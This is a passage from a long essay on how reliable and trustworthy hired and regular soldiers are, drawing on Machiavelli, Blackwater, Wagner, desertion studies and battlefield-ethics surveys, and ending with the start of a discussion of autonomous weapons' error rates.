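While the employer is winning, *d* might be 0.8. Future contracts are then worth 40, so the company will turn down an enemy's offer of 30. If the employer starts to lose, *d* might fall to 0.5, which cuts the value of future contracts to 10. An employer close to defeat is also unlikely to collect any fines, so the company will now accept the same offer. Future contracts and fines therefore do the least to keep the company loyal when the employer most needs it. Deserting may also become more attractive at that point because it gets the company out of a dangerous battle.

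The end of a contract has a similar effect. If the company knows that nobody will rehire it, only the expected punishment of 5 deters it from betraying its employer. The problem can also affect earlier contracts. An employer who expects a betrayal during the last contract will not offer that contract, which makes the one before it the last.

Reputation makes desertion less likely because other employers may be watching. If deserting would cost the company 25 in business elsewhere, it will refuse the 30 it is offered to desert, even while its employer is losing.

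| Situation | Future contracts with this employer | Business with other employers | Expected punishment | Total | Response to an offer of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer winning | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 | Stays |
| Employer losing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Deserts |
| Last contract | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Deserts |
| Employer losing, others watching | 10 | 25 | 0 | 35 | Stays |

For desertion to damage a reputation, other employers have to find out about it and remember who did it. A change of name can make that harder. Common Dreams' *Military Contracting* (2013) points out that Blackwater changed its name to Xe Services and then to Academi within four years.

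In *How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride*, Fahn and Hadjer (2014) use an economic model of a state that cannot see how hard its contractor is trying. It sees only whether the mission succeeded, and a careful company may still fail. They assume that the state cannot fine the company, so it rewards success with profitable new work and can punish failure only by hiring someone else next time. A state that rarely sends forces abroad has little new work to promise, and so is less likely to hire companies at all. A state that lets its own army shrink can make more convincing promises, because the company knows that the state will need it again. Machiavelli saw the same dependence in France and thought it a disaster. Both judgements can be right, because a company that knows the state needs it has more reason to trust the state's promises and also more power over the state.

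Fahn and Hadjer also find that a state may be better off hiring a company even when it expects the company to do worse work than its own army. The company may be cheaper, and a government suffers less political damage when contractors fail or die than when its own soldiers do. The country where the fighting takes place gets the worse service without either benefit.

These models explain reliability but not trustworthiness. In the simple model, the company would behave the same way if it had promised nothing, as long as the payoffs were the same. We could represent something like trustworthiness in Hawley's sense by adding a further penalty for breaking its word. That penalty would be valuable to an employer because it need not shrink when he starts losing. But Machiavelli's remark about Hawkwood is right that an employer cannot measure it from years of good service, because a company with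 no scruples would also have served him well while he was winning.

### Who may walk away?

American military law allows a soldier who deserts in battle to be executed, whereas a contractor who does the same has usually only broken a contract. Cordelli (2023), in *The wrong of mercenarism*, bases her case against hiring combat troops on this difference.

Cordelli argues that a promise gives someone else the authority to decide what you will do. Soldiers give the state the authority to decide whether they must stay when death is likely. She argues that private individuals cannot give up this authority in an employment contract, any more than they can sell themselves into slavery. A logger who agrees to dangerous work may still run when a tree is about to fall on him, whatever he signed. A hired soldier's promise to stay no matter what is therefore invalid. He can make a valid promise that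 keeps his right to leave, but a state that could recruit its own soldiers should not accept it, because the state owes its citizens effective protection.

Baker argues that comradeship and the hope of further contracts can keep hired soldiers at their posts. Cordelli replies that companies can avoid losing contracts by dissolving and re-forming under another name. She also thinks that ordinary reliability is not enough, because states owe their citizens "robust reliability", meaning protection that would survive changes in the protectors' motives. This requires the power to compel the protectors to stay. Cordelli does not want citizens' safety to depend on anyone's goodwill, and Baier defines trust as that kind of dependence. Cordelli's argument favours regular soldiers because the state can force them to stay, which makes them more robustly reliable but no more trustworthy.

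One of Cordelli's supporting arguments is weak. She says that soldiers feel comradeship too, and that armies would not threaten them with punishment if comradeship were sufficient. But this shows only that armies believe the threat is necessary, and many of them wrote their rules for conscripts. The legal contrast between soldiers and contractors is also less sharp than it was. In 2006, the U.S. Congress extended military law to contractors who accompany U.S. forces in operations short of declared war, although prosecutors have hardly used the power. Cordelli cites David Barnes, who found that contractors had broken contracts often enough to warrant investigation, but she gives no rate to compare with desertion among soldiers.

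She sensibly limits her conclusion to exclude very weak states that have no army to use instead, and work with little risk of death, such as operating drones. The village guard post is a borderline case. A guard who walks out leaves the village undefended if the commander has nobody else, but is only a nuisance if there is a reserve asleep nearby.

### The Italian captains

The Italian companies that Machiavelli condemned were also called *condottieri*, after the *condotta*, the contract a captain signed with a city. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) describes a contract from 1363 in which two captains agreed to bring Florence 1,000 mounted men, 800 of them well armed. The captains' own pay was 150 florins a month. Most contracts lasted two to six months, and a captain rarely served the same city twice in a row. In terms of the simple model, *d* was close to zero. City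 officials could inspect the men and their weapons every week or two, but they could hardly stop them from looting the countryside or changing sides, since the company was often the strongest force in the area.

Leeson and Piano argue that rulers who knew all this kept hiring mercenaries for two centuries because armed citizens were a political threat. Florence's militia overthrew the city's rulers in 1250, Genoa's did the same in 1257, and citizen soldiers in Siena tried to do so in 1318. Foreign mercenaries might rob a ruler, but they had little interest in local politics.

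They use a simple model of this. A ruler loses a certain share of his wealth if his whole army is foreign, and proportionally less if only part of it is. Some of his citizens support him, and the rest will try to depose him if he arms them. Suppose an all-foreign army would cost him half his wealth. If half his citizens support him, he does best with an army that is half citizens. If two-thirds or more support him, he should use only citizens, and if a fifth do, citizens should make up only an eighth of his army.

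Venice and Florence fit the prediction. Both used citizen armies in the early thirteenth century. Florence then became politically unstable and switched to mercenaries, while Venice stayed stable and kept its citizen forces longer. Leeson and Piano acknowledge that two cities and qualitative sources cannot establish a cause. Their model also assumes that mercenaries never try to take over, although Sforza did. The model is still useful for Baker's argument because it shows that the soldiers most likely to defend a city might also be the most likely to overthrow its government. A ruler and his subjects could therefore reasonably disagree about which soldiers were reliable.

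Historians have since judged mercenaries less harshly than Machiavelli did, and Michael Mallett's *Mercenaries and their Masters* (1974) contributed much to that change. Mallett distinguished the plundering companies of the fourteenth century from the more professional and settled captains of the fifteenth. The battles were also bloodier than Machiavelli claimed. Machiavelli wrote elsewhere that only one man died at Anghiari in 1440, after falling off his horse, but historians put the dead in the hundreds. According to a review at De Re Militari, a society for medieval military history, Mallett blames Italy's conquest by foreigners on its political divisions rather than on the mercenaries. Another De Re Militari review describes his case as generally well made but criticizes him for going too far in calling every army of the period mercenary in a broad sense. A standing royal company and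 a captain's private band were very different forces, although both drew pay.

The contracts also improved. *Private Military Companies*, a study from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's economics institute, traces how the contracts grew to thousands of words as disputes exposed gaps. Cities added clauses on musters, pay, spoils and loyalty, and provided for binding arbitration. They would not have gone to this trouble if captains had been incapable of keeping their word, though the loyalty clauses show that cities could not take loyalty for granted.

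Hired soldiers sometimes failed their employers for reasons other than greed. The University of Oxford's *Swiss Mercenaries* recounts that Milan and France both hired Swiss units in 1499 and 1500, which then faced each other in rival armies. The Swiss Confederation intervened, and the soldiers on both sides went home. Their commitment to their employers had conflicted with their commitment to their own government.

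### Blackwater in Iraq

Blackwater guarded American diplomats in Iraq for the State Department. In October 2007, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform prepared a memorandum on the company, based mostly on its own incident reports. Blackwater guards had fired their weapons in at least 195 incidents since the start of 2005, an average of 1.4 a week. Their contract allowed only defensive force, but according to the company's reports they shot first in more than 80 percent of cases. They usually fired from moving vehicles and drove on without checking whether they had hit anyone, so the reports probably undercount the dead and injured. The company had dismissed 122 people from the contract, for reasons that included misusing weapons, drugs and alcohol.

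Blackwater was very reliable at keeping its clients alive. Its founder, Erik Prince, told the committee that nobody under its protection had been killed or seriously injured. But its record looks terrible if the task includes not shooting Iraqis who pose no threat. The guards answered to the State Department, which valued its diplomats' lives, and the Iraqis in the surrounding traffic had no say in the contract.

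The committee was meeting because Blackwater guards had opened fire on 16 September 2007 in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. They killed 17 Iraqi civilians by the usual count. Some accounts, including Calcara's, give 14, the number of killings that FBI investigators found unjustified.

For years, contractors in Iraq had little reason to expect punishment. *In Defence of Mercenarism* (Fabre, 2010) notes that an order by the American occupation authority had exempted them from the jurisdiction of Iraqi courts. They could be prosecuted under American law at home, but Fabre finds no contractor prosecuted for crimes in Iraq before December 2008, although American soldiers were already facing war-crimes charges. She argues that if a state may buy guns to fight a just war, it may also buy the services of people who use them, but she thinks hired soldiers should face the same punishments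 as soldiers in uniform.

That December, prosecutors charged five of the guards, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A judge dismissed the charges a year later because the prosecution had relied on statements the guards had to make to keep their jobs. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014, a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. By 2019, after further appeals and another trial, the guard convicted of murder had a life sentence and the other three had sentences of twelve to fifteen years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. The company lost its work in Iraq, but Fahn and Hadjer report that it won new American contracts in Afghanistan.

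How readily hired guards shoot seems to depend on what their company teaches them, not just on the fact that they are hired. *Private Security Companies during the Iraq War* (Scott Fitzsimmons, 2015) compares Blackwater and DynCorp, which protected American officials for the same department in the same years. Blackwater's guards fired far more often and killed and seriously injured far more people. Fitzsimmons attributes the difference to what the companies taught their employees. Blackwater encouraged its guards to use initiative, shoot early, and put the client's safety above everything else.

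The comparison covers only two companies, and Blackwater worked mainly in Baghdad, where the danger was greater, so the companies' cultures may not explain the whole gap. But both companies' guards worked for pay under similar contracts, so pay alone cannot explain it either. A commander choosing guards for the village road would learn more from a company's training and shooting record than from its status as a private company.

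### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group, a Russian company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, came much closer to Machiavelli's able captain. It fought in Syria and several African countries, and in May 2023 it captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut after months of fighting. Prigozhin said some 20,000 of his men had died there. About half of them were convicts whom he had promised pardons, and former members described executions of men who retreated. Wagner was therefore an extreme case of hired force, in which men fought out of fear as well as for pay.

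Prigozhin had been feuding with Russia's defence ministry for months. In June 2023, the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 23 June, he rebelled. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don with little resistance, and a column drove north toward Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft and killing their crews. Prigozhin said the column came within 200 kilometres of the capital. He turned it back the next day under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and died in a plane crash two months later.

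The incentive model fits the timing of Prigozhin's rebellion well. A company with a secure future has a lot to lose by rebelling, but Prigozhin's business was about to lose its independence whatever he did. The model is less able to explain his apparent belief that he could force President Putin to dismiss the defence minister, because it doesn't account for pride or misjudgement.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries* treats the Wagner mutiny as confirmation that any ruler who stakes his power on mercenaries is making a mistake. The mutiny does confirm that an effective hired force can threaten its employer. But Wagner was also not under the legal control that Machiavelli's own defence of citizen armies depended on. Putin admitted afterwards that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles in a year, and that Russian law did not recognise private military companies.

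### Colombians in Darfur

In the best-documented recent case, the hired soldiers could not trust the people who hired them. Since 2024, hundreds of retired Colombian soldiers have fought in Sudan for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army. Several told Colombian journalists that they had signed up for security work in the United Arab Emirates and learned on the way that they were going to Sudan. In December 2025, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned four people and four companies for recruiting them. The Treasury said the Colombians had served as infantry, artillerymen, drone pilots and instructors, and that some had trained children to fight. It also said they had taken part in the battle for El Fasher, where the RSF massacred civilians after capturing the city in October 2025. The Emirates deny supporting the RSF.

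McFate writes that the Emirates had earlier hired 1,800 Latin American veterans for the war in Yemen at two to four times their old pay, which was still far less than American or British fighters would have cost. These veterans were in the position Fraser describes, with skills that few civilian employers want and an offer that is hard to refuse. Cordelli also predicts the deception, because employers have a reason to mislead hired soldiers about the danger if they are free to leave. Men who discover the deception in the desert, far from home, may stay and fight, but we can't infer from this whether they would keep an honest bargain.

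The deception does not excuse what some of them did afterwards. Sorcha MacLeod, who chairs the UN working group on mercenaries, warned in ADF's *Preying on Instability* (2025) of an "ever-mounting risk of grave human rights abuses and war crimes" as more such fighters enter conflicts.

### The record of regular armies

Baker responds to such cases by pointing out that national armies have carried out far more coups and atrocities than contractors have. In absolute numbers, this is certainly right. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. A month after Wagner's march, Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president it was supposed to protect.

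However, we cannot tell from the count which kind of soldier is more dangerous. Powell and Thyne include only plotters from within a country's own military or government, so foreign mercenaries who invaded to seize power would not appear in their figures. Regular soldiers also vastly outnumber hired combatants. To compare the two, we would need to know how many forces of each kind had an opportunity to seize power and did not take it, which would be very hard to count. The totals do show that serving in a national army does not guarantee a soldier's loyalty.

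Abuses by hired soldiers are hard to separate from those by regular soldiers because the two often work together. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters, whom witnesses and Western governments identified as Wagner's, killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, according to UN investigators. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025, and the Russian defence ministry's Africa Corps replaced it with many of the same men. Six months later, refugees told the Associated Press about killings and sexual assaults by the new force. Refugees' accounts cannot establish whether the rate of abuse changed, but they do not support the idea that bringing a company under a ministry will by itself make its members behave better.

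In Sudan, too, the regular army's conduct offers little evidence that regular soldiers are more trustworthy than hired ones. In 2021 the army joined the RSF in overthrowing a government led partly by civilians, and UN investigators have found that both forces have committed war crimes since they began fighting each other in 2023.

Baker compares contractors to box cutters, which hijackers can misuse but which are not evil in themselves, and argues that we should look at who is using them and why. Baker is right to blame the governments behind Blackwater and Wagner, but the comparison leaves out the hired soldier's own interests. Unlike a box cutter, a company that makes its money from war has something to gain from another one.

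### What contracts and courts can replace

Governments that hire armed companies need substitutes for the controls they have over their own soldiers. A contract can provide some of these by requiring background checks, training, cameras and rules for opening fire, and by tying pay to results. McFate reports that Syria gave mercenaries who captured territory rights to the oil and minerals there. Such a reward gives a company good reason to fight hard, but no reason to avoid harming the people who live there.

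A contract cannot specify what the village guard should do about every pickup truck, and it does not give the commander the authority over him that an officer has over a soldier. Even sensible reforms have drawbacks. Fahn and Hadjer argue that open competitive bidding can make companies perform worse, because a government that must take the best bid cannot promise to reward good service with more work. But closed bidding makes corruption more likely, and it did not prevent the failures in Iraq.

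The Montreux Document helps governments that want to behave well. It restates their legal duties and recommends practices such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and ending the contract after serious misconduct. It is not binding, and no court or inspectors enforce it. Russia, the country behind the most dangerous company of recent years, does not support it. The UN working group on mercenaries has proposed that governments not hire companies for combat or interrogation at all, and Common Dreams endorses this stricter approach.

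Criminal law comes closest to Machiavelli's remedy of restraining captains by law. Prosecutors can charge individual guards, even if their company changes its name. To do so, they need a law that covers the guards, evidence from a war zone, and a government that wants a conviction. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* adds that outsourcing spreads decisions about force among so many people that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Victims can sometimes sue the company instead. In 2024, an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, sixteen years after the case began.

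The threat of prosecution gives the guard on the village road a reason not to shoot carelessly at the pickup, provided he expects someone to investigate. Like the commander's camera, it does not deter him on a night when he is sure nobody will find out. A uniformed soldier on the same road has the same opportunity to shoot undetected. The commander cannot tell from a contract or a uniform which of them would hold his fire, so he has to learn that from how each has behaved when shooting would have been easy and safe.

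## How reliable are human soldiers under fire?

A guard can behave well for months on a quiet road and still fail the first time someone shoots at him. He may fail in will, by hiding, running away or deserting. He may fail in skill, by missing or by firing at a patrol from his own side. Or he may fail in conscience, by harming people the law protects, such as villagers and prisoners. A commander can't always tell which kind of failure has occurred. If the guard lets the unlit pickup through and it blows up in the village, he may have frozen, seen it too late, or decided he had no right to shoot. The best-known claim about soldiers in battle has the same problem.

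### Did most riflemen hold their fire?

S. L. A. Marshall was a newspaperman who became the U.S. Army's chief historian in Europe during the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only about 15 percent of the men in an American infantry company fired at the enemy at any point in an engagement, and 25 percent in the best companies. He attributed this partly to fear and partly to an upbringing that had taught the men not to hurt anyone. By the Korean War, he reported, the figure had risen to 55 percent, and he credited changes in training that he had recommended.

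Marshall said the figures came from group interviews, in which he gathered the survivors of a company and spent two to four days going over a single day's fighting with them. He had worked this way on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943. In the book he claimed to have repeated it with about 400 companies, but the number was 603 in his lectures and "something over 500" by 1957.

The historian Roger Spiller checked these claims in 1988. At the pace Marshall described, 400 interviews would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Marshall's assistant John Westover, who usually sat in on the interviews, could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Spiller found no sign of statistics in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks, and concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention". American Heritage's *The Secret of the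 Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* adds the findings of Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe and took the claim as an insult to his men. Marshall had written that he led troops in combat in the First World War, but Leinbaugh found records that placed him in an engineer regiment building roads and delousing stations.

Even Makin, the battle Marshall studied most closely, does not fit his claim. The Army's official account, which he drafted, describes an engineer running along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees. Men began firing at bushes and trees. The engineer admitted he had seen nobody and only heard shooting, but the men kept firing even after shouted orders to stop.

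For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea. Brennan remembered that Marshall asked open-ended questions and scribbled a few notes, and that firing came up only in passing. Chambers thinks Marshall's original figure was probably a guess.

Westover defended his old boss, Marshall, in a letter published in American Heritage as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He conceded that Marshall had done perhaps a hundred interviews in the war and had put a number on something he couldn't measure. But he insisted that they had often discussed how many men fired, and that he had seen many soldiers skulk or move only under direct orders. Westover was loyal to Marshall, but he had also been in combat, so his testimony is some reason to think that failures of will were common, though it doesn't support Marshall's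 figure of 15 percent.

Engen (2011) argues in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that even accurate figures would not show that the men were unwilling to kill. Marshall could at best have asked each company about one action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time. A rifleman may also hold his fire because he has no target, because his sergeant told him to wait, or because a shot would show the enemy where he is. The Canadian army trained its infantry to wait, and in their wartime reports Canadian officers complained about too much shooting and hardly ever about too little. British and Canadian weapons specialists also questioned men from more than 100 rifle companies in northwest Europe and apparently did not find the problem Marshall described.

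The Canadian evidence cannot establish how Americans behaved, and Engen notes that some U.S. Army reports identified men not firing as a problem. But other American reports identified too much firing as a problem. When the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's team surveyed American troops about the mistakes of new replacements, the troops cited shooting before they could see a target far more often than freezing. The commander at the village should therefore worry at least as much about a new guard firing at the pickup too soon as about him not firing at all.

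### Why soldiers stay

Desertion is another failure of will, and it is easier to count than refusing to shoot because it leaves more of a record. In 1948, the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz published a study of why German units in the west had kept fighting when the war was clearly lost. Drawing on interrogations of prisoners, they argued that politics mattered little to most of the men. A soldier fought on as long as his "primary group", the handful of men he ate and slept beside, stayed together under leaders who looked after him. The deserters were mostly men who had never fitted into such a group. Shils and Janowitz also found a hard core of convinced Nazis, perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enlisted men, who helped hold units together.

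Prisoners had good reason to tell their captors that they cared nothing for Nazism. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that the theory fails on the Eastern Front, where the army kept fighting even though casualties were so heavy that few primary groups can have lasted long. He attributes this to indoctrination and terror. German military courts had roughly 15,000 of their own soldiers executed, which gives some support to Cordelli's point about the power to compel soldiers to stay.

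In a 2003 paper, the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn used service records from the Union army in the American Civil War instead of prisoners' accounts. They found that men were less likely to desert from companies whose members were similar in traits such as age, birthplace and occupation. This is better evidence that the company matters, because the records show what the men did. However, men who enlisted alongside their neighbours may also have stayed because news of a desertion would reach home.

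Cohesion does not always serve the principal. In the First World War, opposing units on quiet parts of the front sometimes kept informal truces, and a close-knit group is well placed to keep one. Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin argued in 2006 that researchers had confused how much soldiers like each other with how committed they are to a shared task, and that only commitment to the task has much to do with performance. For a commander who wants the guard post held, it matters less whether the guards are friends than whether they agree that the post is worth holding. None of this research gives reason to think that the bond between soldiers depends on who pays them.

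### Absence in the Russia-Ukraine war

Ukrainian law distinguishes a soldier who leaves his unit without permission from a deserter, who means never to come back. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Lenta.ru's *Нацполиция Украины раскрыла данные о числе найденых дезертиров ВСУ* (2026) reports that Ukraine's national police registered 33,800 reports of absence in a year and a half and located 12,500 of the men, but Lenta.ru's *Стало известно о бегстве полумиллиона бойцов ВСУ* (2026) cites a claim by Russian security officials that about 480,000 have left.

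The Russian number comes through a Russian news site from Ukraine's enemy, which has an interest in a large one. The police number counts reports over a limited period, so it can be accurate without contradicting the minister. None of these figures shows how many men ran from battle. One soldier may leave twice, and some leave one brigade to join another. Lenta.ru's *На Украине резко подскочил уровень дезертирства* (2026) reports that convictions for absence rose by almost 44 percent in 2026, but convictions also rise when prosecutors work through a backlog. Still, Ukraine has fewer than a million people under arms, so even the minister's figure is very large for a citizen army defending its own country.

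Some desertion is clearly planned. Myronyshena (2026), in *Ukrainian soldiers use training in Germany to desert*, relays a report in *Die Zeit* that more than 80 soldiers deserted while training in one German state. They were not under fire, and they had time to think about going back and a chance not to. Their decision looks more like a hired company's choice to quit when a contract is no longer worth the risk than like panic.

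Leadership seems to make a difference too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026) quotes the brigade's commander, Ihor Mykhailenko, as saying it was losing up to 380 men a month when he took over that spring and has since become better at keeping them. He is judging his own work, and a brigade's losses also depend on where it is fighting. But when men stay away from one commander and come back to another, a change in their character is not the reason.

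Russia's desertion figures may include soldiers who never deserted. According to RFE/RL's *Deserted Or Dead?*, relatives and activists say that the Russian army lists soldiers as absent when they have probably been killed or captured, to avoid paying what it owes. If so, the state broke its agreement with men who had signed up partly for high wages.

### Hitting the wrong target

Many soldiers who stay and fight make terrible mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, almost a quarter, and injured 72 of the 467 who were wounded. Most of the American tanks and armoured vehicles hit in the war were hit by American fire.

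The proportion is so high partly because the Iraqis did so little damage. Thirty-five deaths among half a million troops is a low rate, and would have been a tiny share of the losses in a harder war. But the problem was not new. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reviewed earlier wars in a 1993 report and concluded that friendly fire caused far more than the usual estimate of 2 percent of casualties.

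In the desert, gunners could hit a vehicle from further away than they could recognise it. At night or in blowing sand, a tank two kilometres away looks like a warm smudge through a thermal sight. Good visibility does not always prevent mistakes. On a clear morning in April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq flew past a pair of helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi gunships, and shot them down. The helicopters were U.S. Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died. The pilots had not expected friendly helicopters there, and their electronic check had not identified any.

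Fear also makes people see threats that aren't there. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had Dutch police officers decide in an instant whether to fire at suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. The officers fired at more of the surrendering suspects when they faced a device that shot plastic pellets back at them. The effect may well be worse at a real guard post, where the threat could be a truck bomb rather than a painful pellet.

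Tired people also think badly. Harris Lieberman and colleagues (2005) tested soldiers from an elite American unit during 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat, with hardly any sleep. By the end, the soldiers' attention, memory and reasoning had declined more than is typical of drunk people. In a Norwegian experiment that Rolf Larsen published in 2001, instructors ordered cadets who had gone days almost without sleep to open fire on targets. The cadets expected dummies, but the targets were living people, and the instructors had secretly made the weapons harmless. More than half the cadets fired. Some may not have noticed the people, a failure of skill, and others may have noticed and obeyed anyway, a failure of conscience, though an exhausted soldier might not be able to say which it was.

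### Mistreating civilians

Armies seldom ask their soldiers whether they have abused anyone, but the U.S. Army did so in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. Its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed troops during their deployment, added questions about ethics to an anonymous questionnaire given to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, reports that in the same survey 17 percent of each group agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

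The published figures on conduct don't quite match. In the Army's summary, 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating noncombatants or damaging their property. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for the soldiers alone: 13 percent had needlessly damaged property, 6 percent had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant, and 37 percent had insulted or cursed one. It also reports that 44 percent would turn in a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas the Associated Press gave 55 percent at the time. On either figure, a commander would be unwise to count on hearing about such abuse, since the loyalty that keeps soldiers at their posts probably also discourages them from reporting one another.

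These are soldiers' own reports, and some soldiers will have hidden what they did, even on an anonymous form. The phrase "when it was not necessary" also leaves each soldier to decide what was necessary. The questions about conduct cover only acts much less serious than murder, so the survey cannot show how often soldiers commit the worst crimes.

Mistreatment was unevenly spread. The acting Army Surgeon General, Gale Pollock, told reporters that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, 2007). These factors often occur together, so Warner and colleagues tried to separate them in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade. They scored each soldier's combat experience from 0 to 45, counting events such as ambushes, sniper fire and handling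 human remains. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a soldier had hit someone or damaged property needlessly by about 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which roughly doubles the odds.

Once Warner and colleagues took combat into account, post-traumatic stress made no difference to the odds of mistreatment. Soldiers with depression had nearly three times the odds, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 28 soldiers in the sample had admitted to mistreatment, so the study could have missed real effects. The analysis also left out anger, so it cannot show whether combat leads to mistreatment by making soldiers angry or whether those who fight most meet more civilians.

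That survey was mainly meant to test a training programme. Over the winter of 2007–08, officers and sergeants in the brigade led their own subordinates in 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Three months later, the soldiers' answers looked much better than those of a sample from the same brigade before the training.

| Soldiers who reported that they... | Before training (397) | After training (421) |
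|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a noncombatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a member of their unit mistreat one | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a member of their unit for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report one for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6% | 64.4% |

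All of these changes are statistically significant except the drop in hitting and kicking. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who have just heard the right answers from their own sergeant may repeat them on a form. But the second group had seen more combat, which should have made its record worse. The fall in the number who had seen others mistreat someone is also encouraging, because a soldier has less reason to hide what somebody else did. The soldiers had also learned that their leaders cared about the matter, and Warner and colleagues think this counted for more than the films. It may explain how an hour or so of talk from a sergeant could have so large an effect.

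### What restrains fighters

A 2004 study by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard for the International Committee of the Red Cross examined the same question across a much wider range of fighters. It found that people who knew the law of war and agreed with it still broke it, because they obeyed their superiors, went along with their group, and found ways to justify it to themselves. The study recommended relying on orders, training and punishment more than on moral persuasion. The Red Cross then trained armed groups in the law and pressed them to write it into their own rules, according to ODI, a British think tank.

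This advice assumes that fighters obey their commander. Terry and McQuinn (2018), in *Behind the scenes*, point out that many newer armed groups have loose command structures and shifting alliances. They led a second study, the ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), in which six scholars spent two years on eight case studies in five countries. The study found that the sources of restraint vary with how a force is organised. Orders and drill strongly influence soldiers in a regular army, whereas fighters in a loosely organised group may listen more to one another or to the community they live in. The study also revised the earlier advice about persuasion, finding that the law restrains soldiers better when they see it as part of who they are.

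The researchers also surveyed more than 400 Australian soldiers. In one scenario, they varied the conclusion of a legal assessment and the opinion of the rest of the unit. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, both influenced officers more than enlisted soldiers, and officers were most restrained when the two were combined. The soldiers were answering a hypothetical question and were not under fire, and the experiments on fear and fatigue give reason not to take their answers at face value. But the answers fit the results from Iraq, where soldiers became more willing to report abuse after their own leaders had talked to them about it.

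### Trusting a soldier's character

Figures from Iraq suggest that soldiers' character affects how they behave in war, although some philosophers conclude that it counts for very little. John Doris and Dominic Murphy argued in 2007 that combat distorts perception and judgement so badly that soldiers who commit atrocities are often not morally responsible for them. Of the 139 soldiers in the later Iraq survey who spent more than 20 hours a week off the base, 16 (12 percent) admitted to hitting someone or damaging property needlessly, compared with 4 percent of the others. Exposure made a large difference, but nearly nine in ten of the most exposed soldiers reported doing neither. Some of them had better sergeants or better luck, and some were probably lying, but it would be strange if none of the difference between them and the 16 came from the soldiers themselves.

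The commander at the village still has reason to prefer an honest and even-tempered guard, but he can't assume that the guard will behave after an ambush as he did during a quiet spring. On Baier's account, the commander is relying on the guard's goodwill toward the people on the road, and the guard may lose that goodwill in an afternoon if one of them kills his friend. On Hawley's account, the guard has a commitment and may sincerely mean to keep it, but his intentions won't help him tell a bomb from a woman in labour after thirty hours awake. Trusting the guard therefore also means trusting the sergeant who leads him and whoever draws up the roster.

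It also complicates the argument that machines would do better because they never get tired or angry, since there is no single human record to compare them with. A rested guard with a good sergeant and an exhausted one with a bad sergeant set very different standards, and the commander has much control over which one is on the road. If he keeps a guard at the post for a third night running, a week after a bomb killed the guard's closest friend, and the guard fires on the pickup, the husband has a complaint against the commander as well as the guard.

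## How reliable is a weapon that selects its own targets, and how can anyone tell?

A commander will find it surprisingly hard to learn how often a sentry gun would fire on the wrong vehicle. The gun has real advantages over a human guard, because it doesn't tire by a third night on duty or grieve for a friend killed by a bomb, but he can't infer its error rate from those advantages.

### A probability with conditions attached

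Reliability is a conditional probability, so any figure for it holds only for the task, conditions and user it was measured with.

Suppose the gun makes the right decision about 999 in every 1,000 vehicles that drive with their headlights on, but only 950 in every 1,000 that drive without them. (These numbers are invented.) If one vehicle in a hundred drives without headlights, the gun is right overall 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 99.85 percent of the time. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a commander worried about the unlit pickup needs to know that the gun gets one unlit vehicle in twenty wrong.

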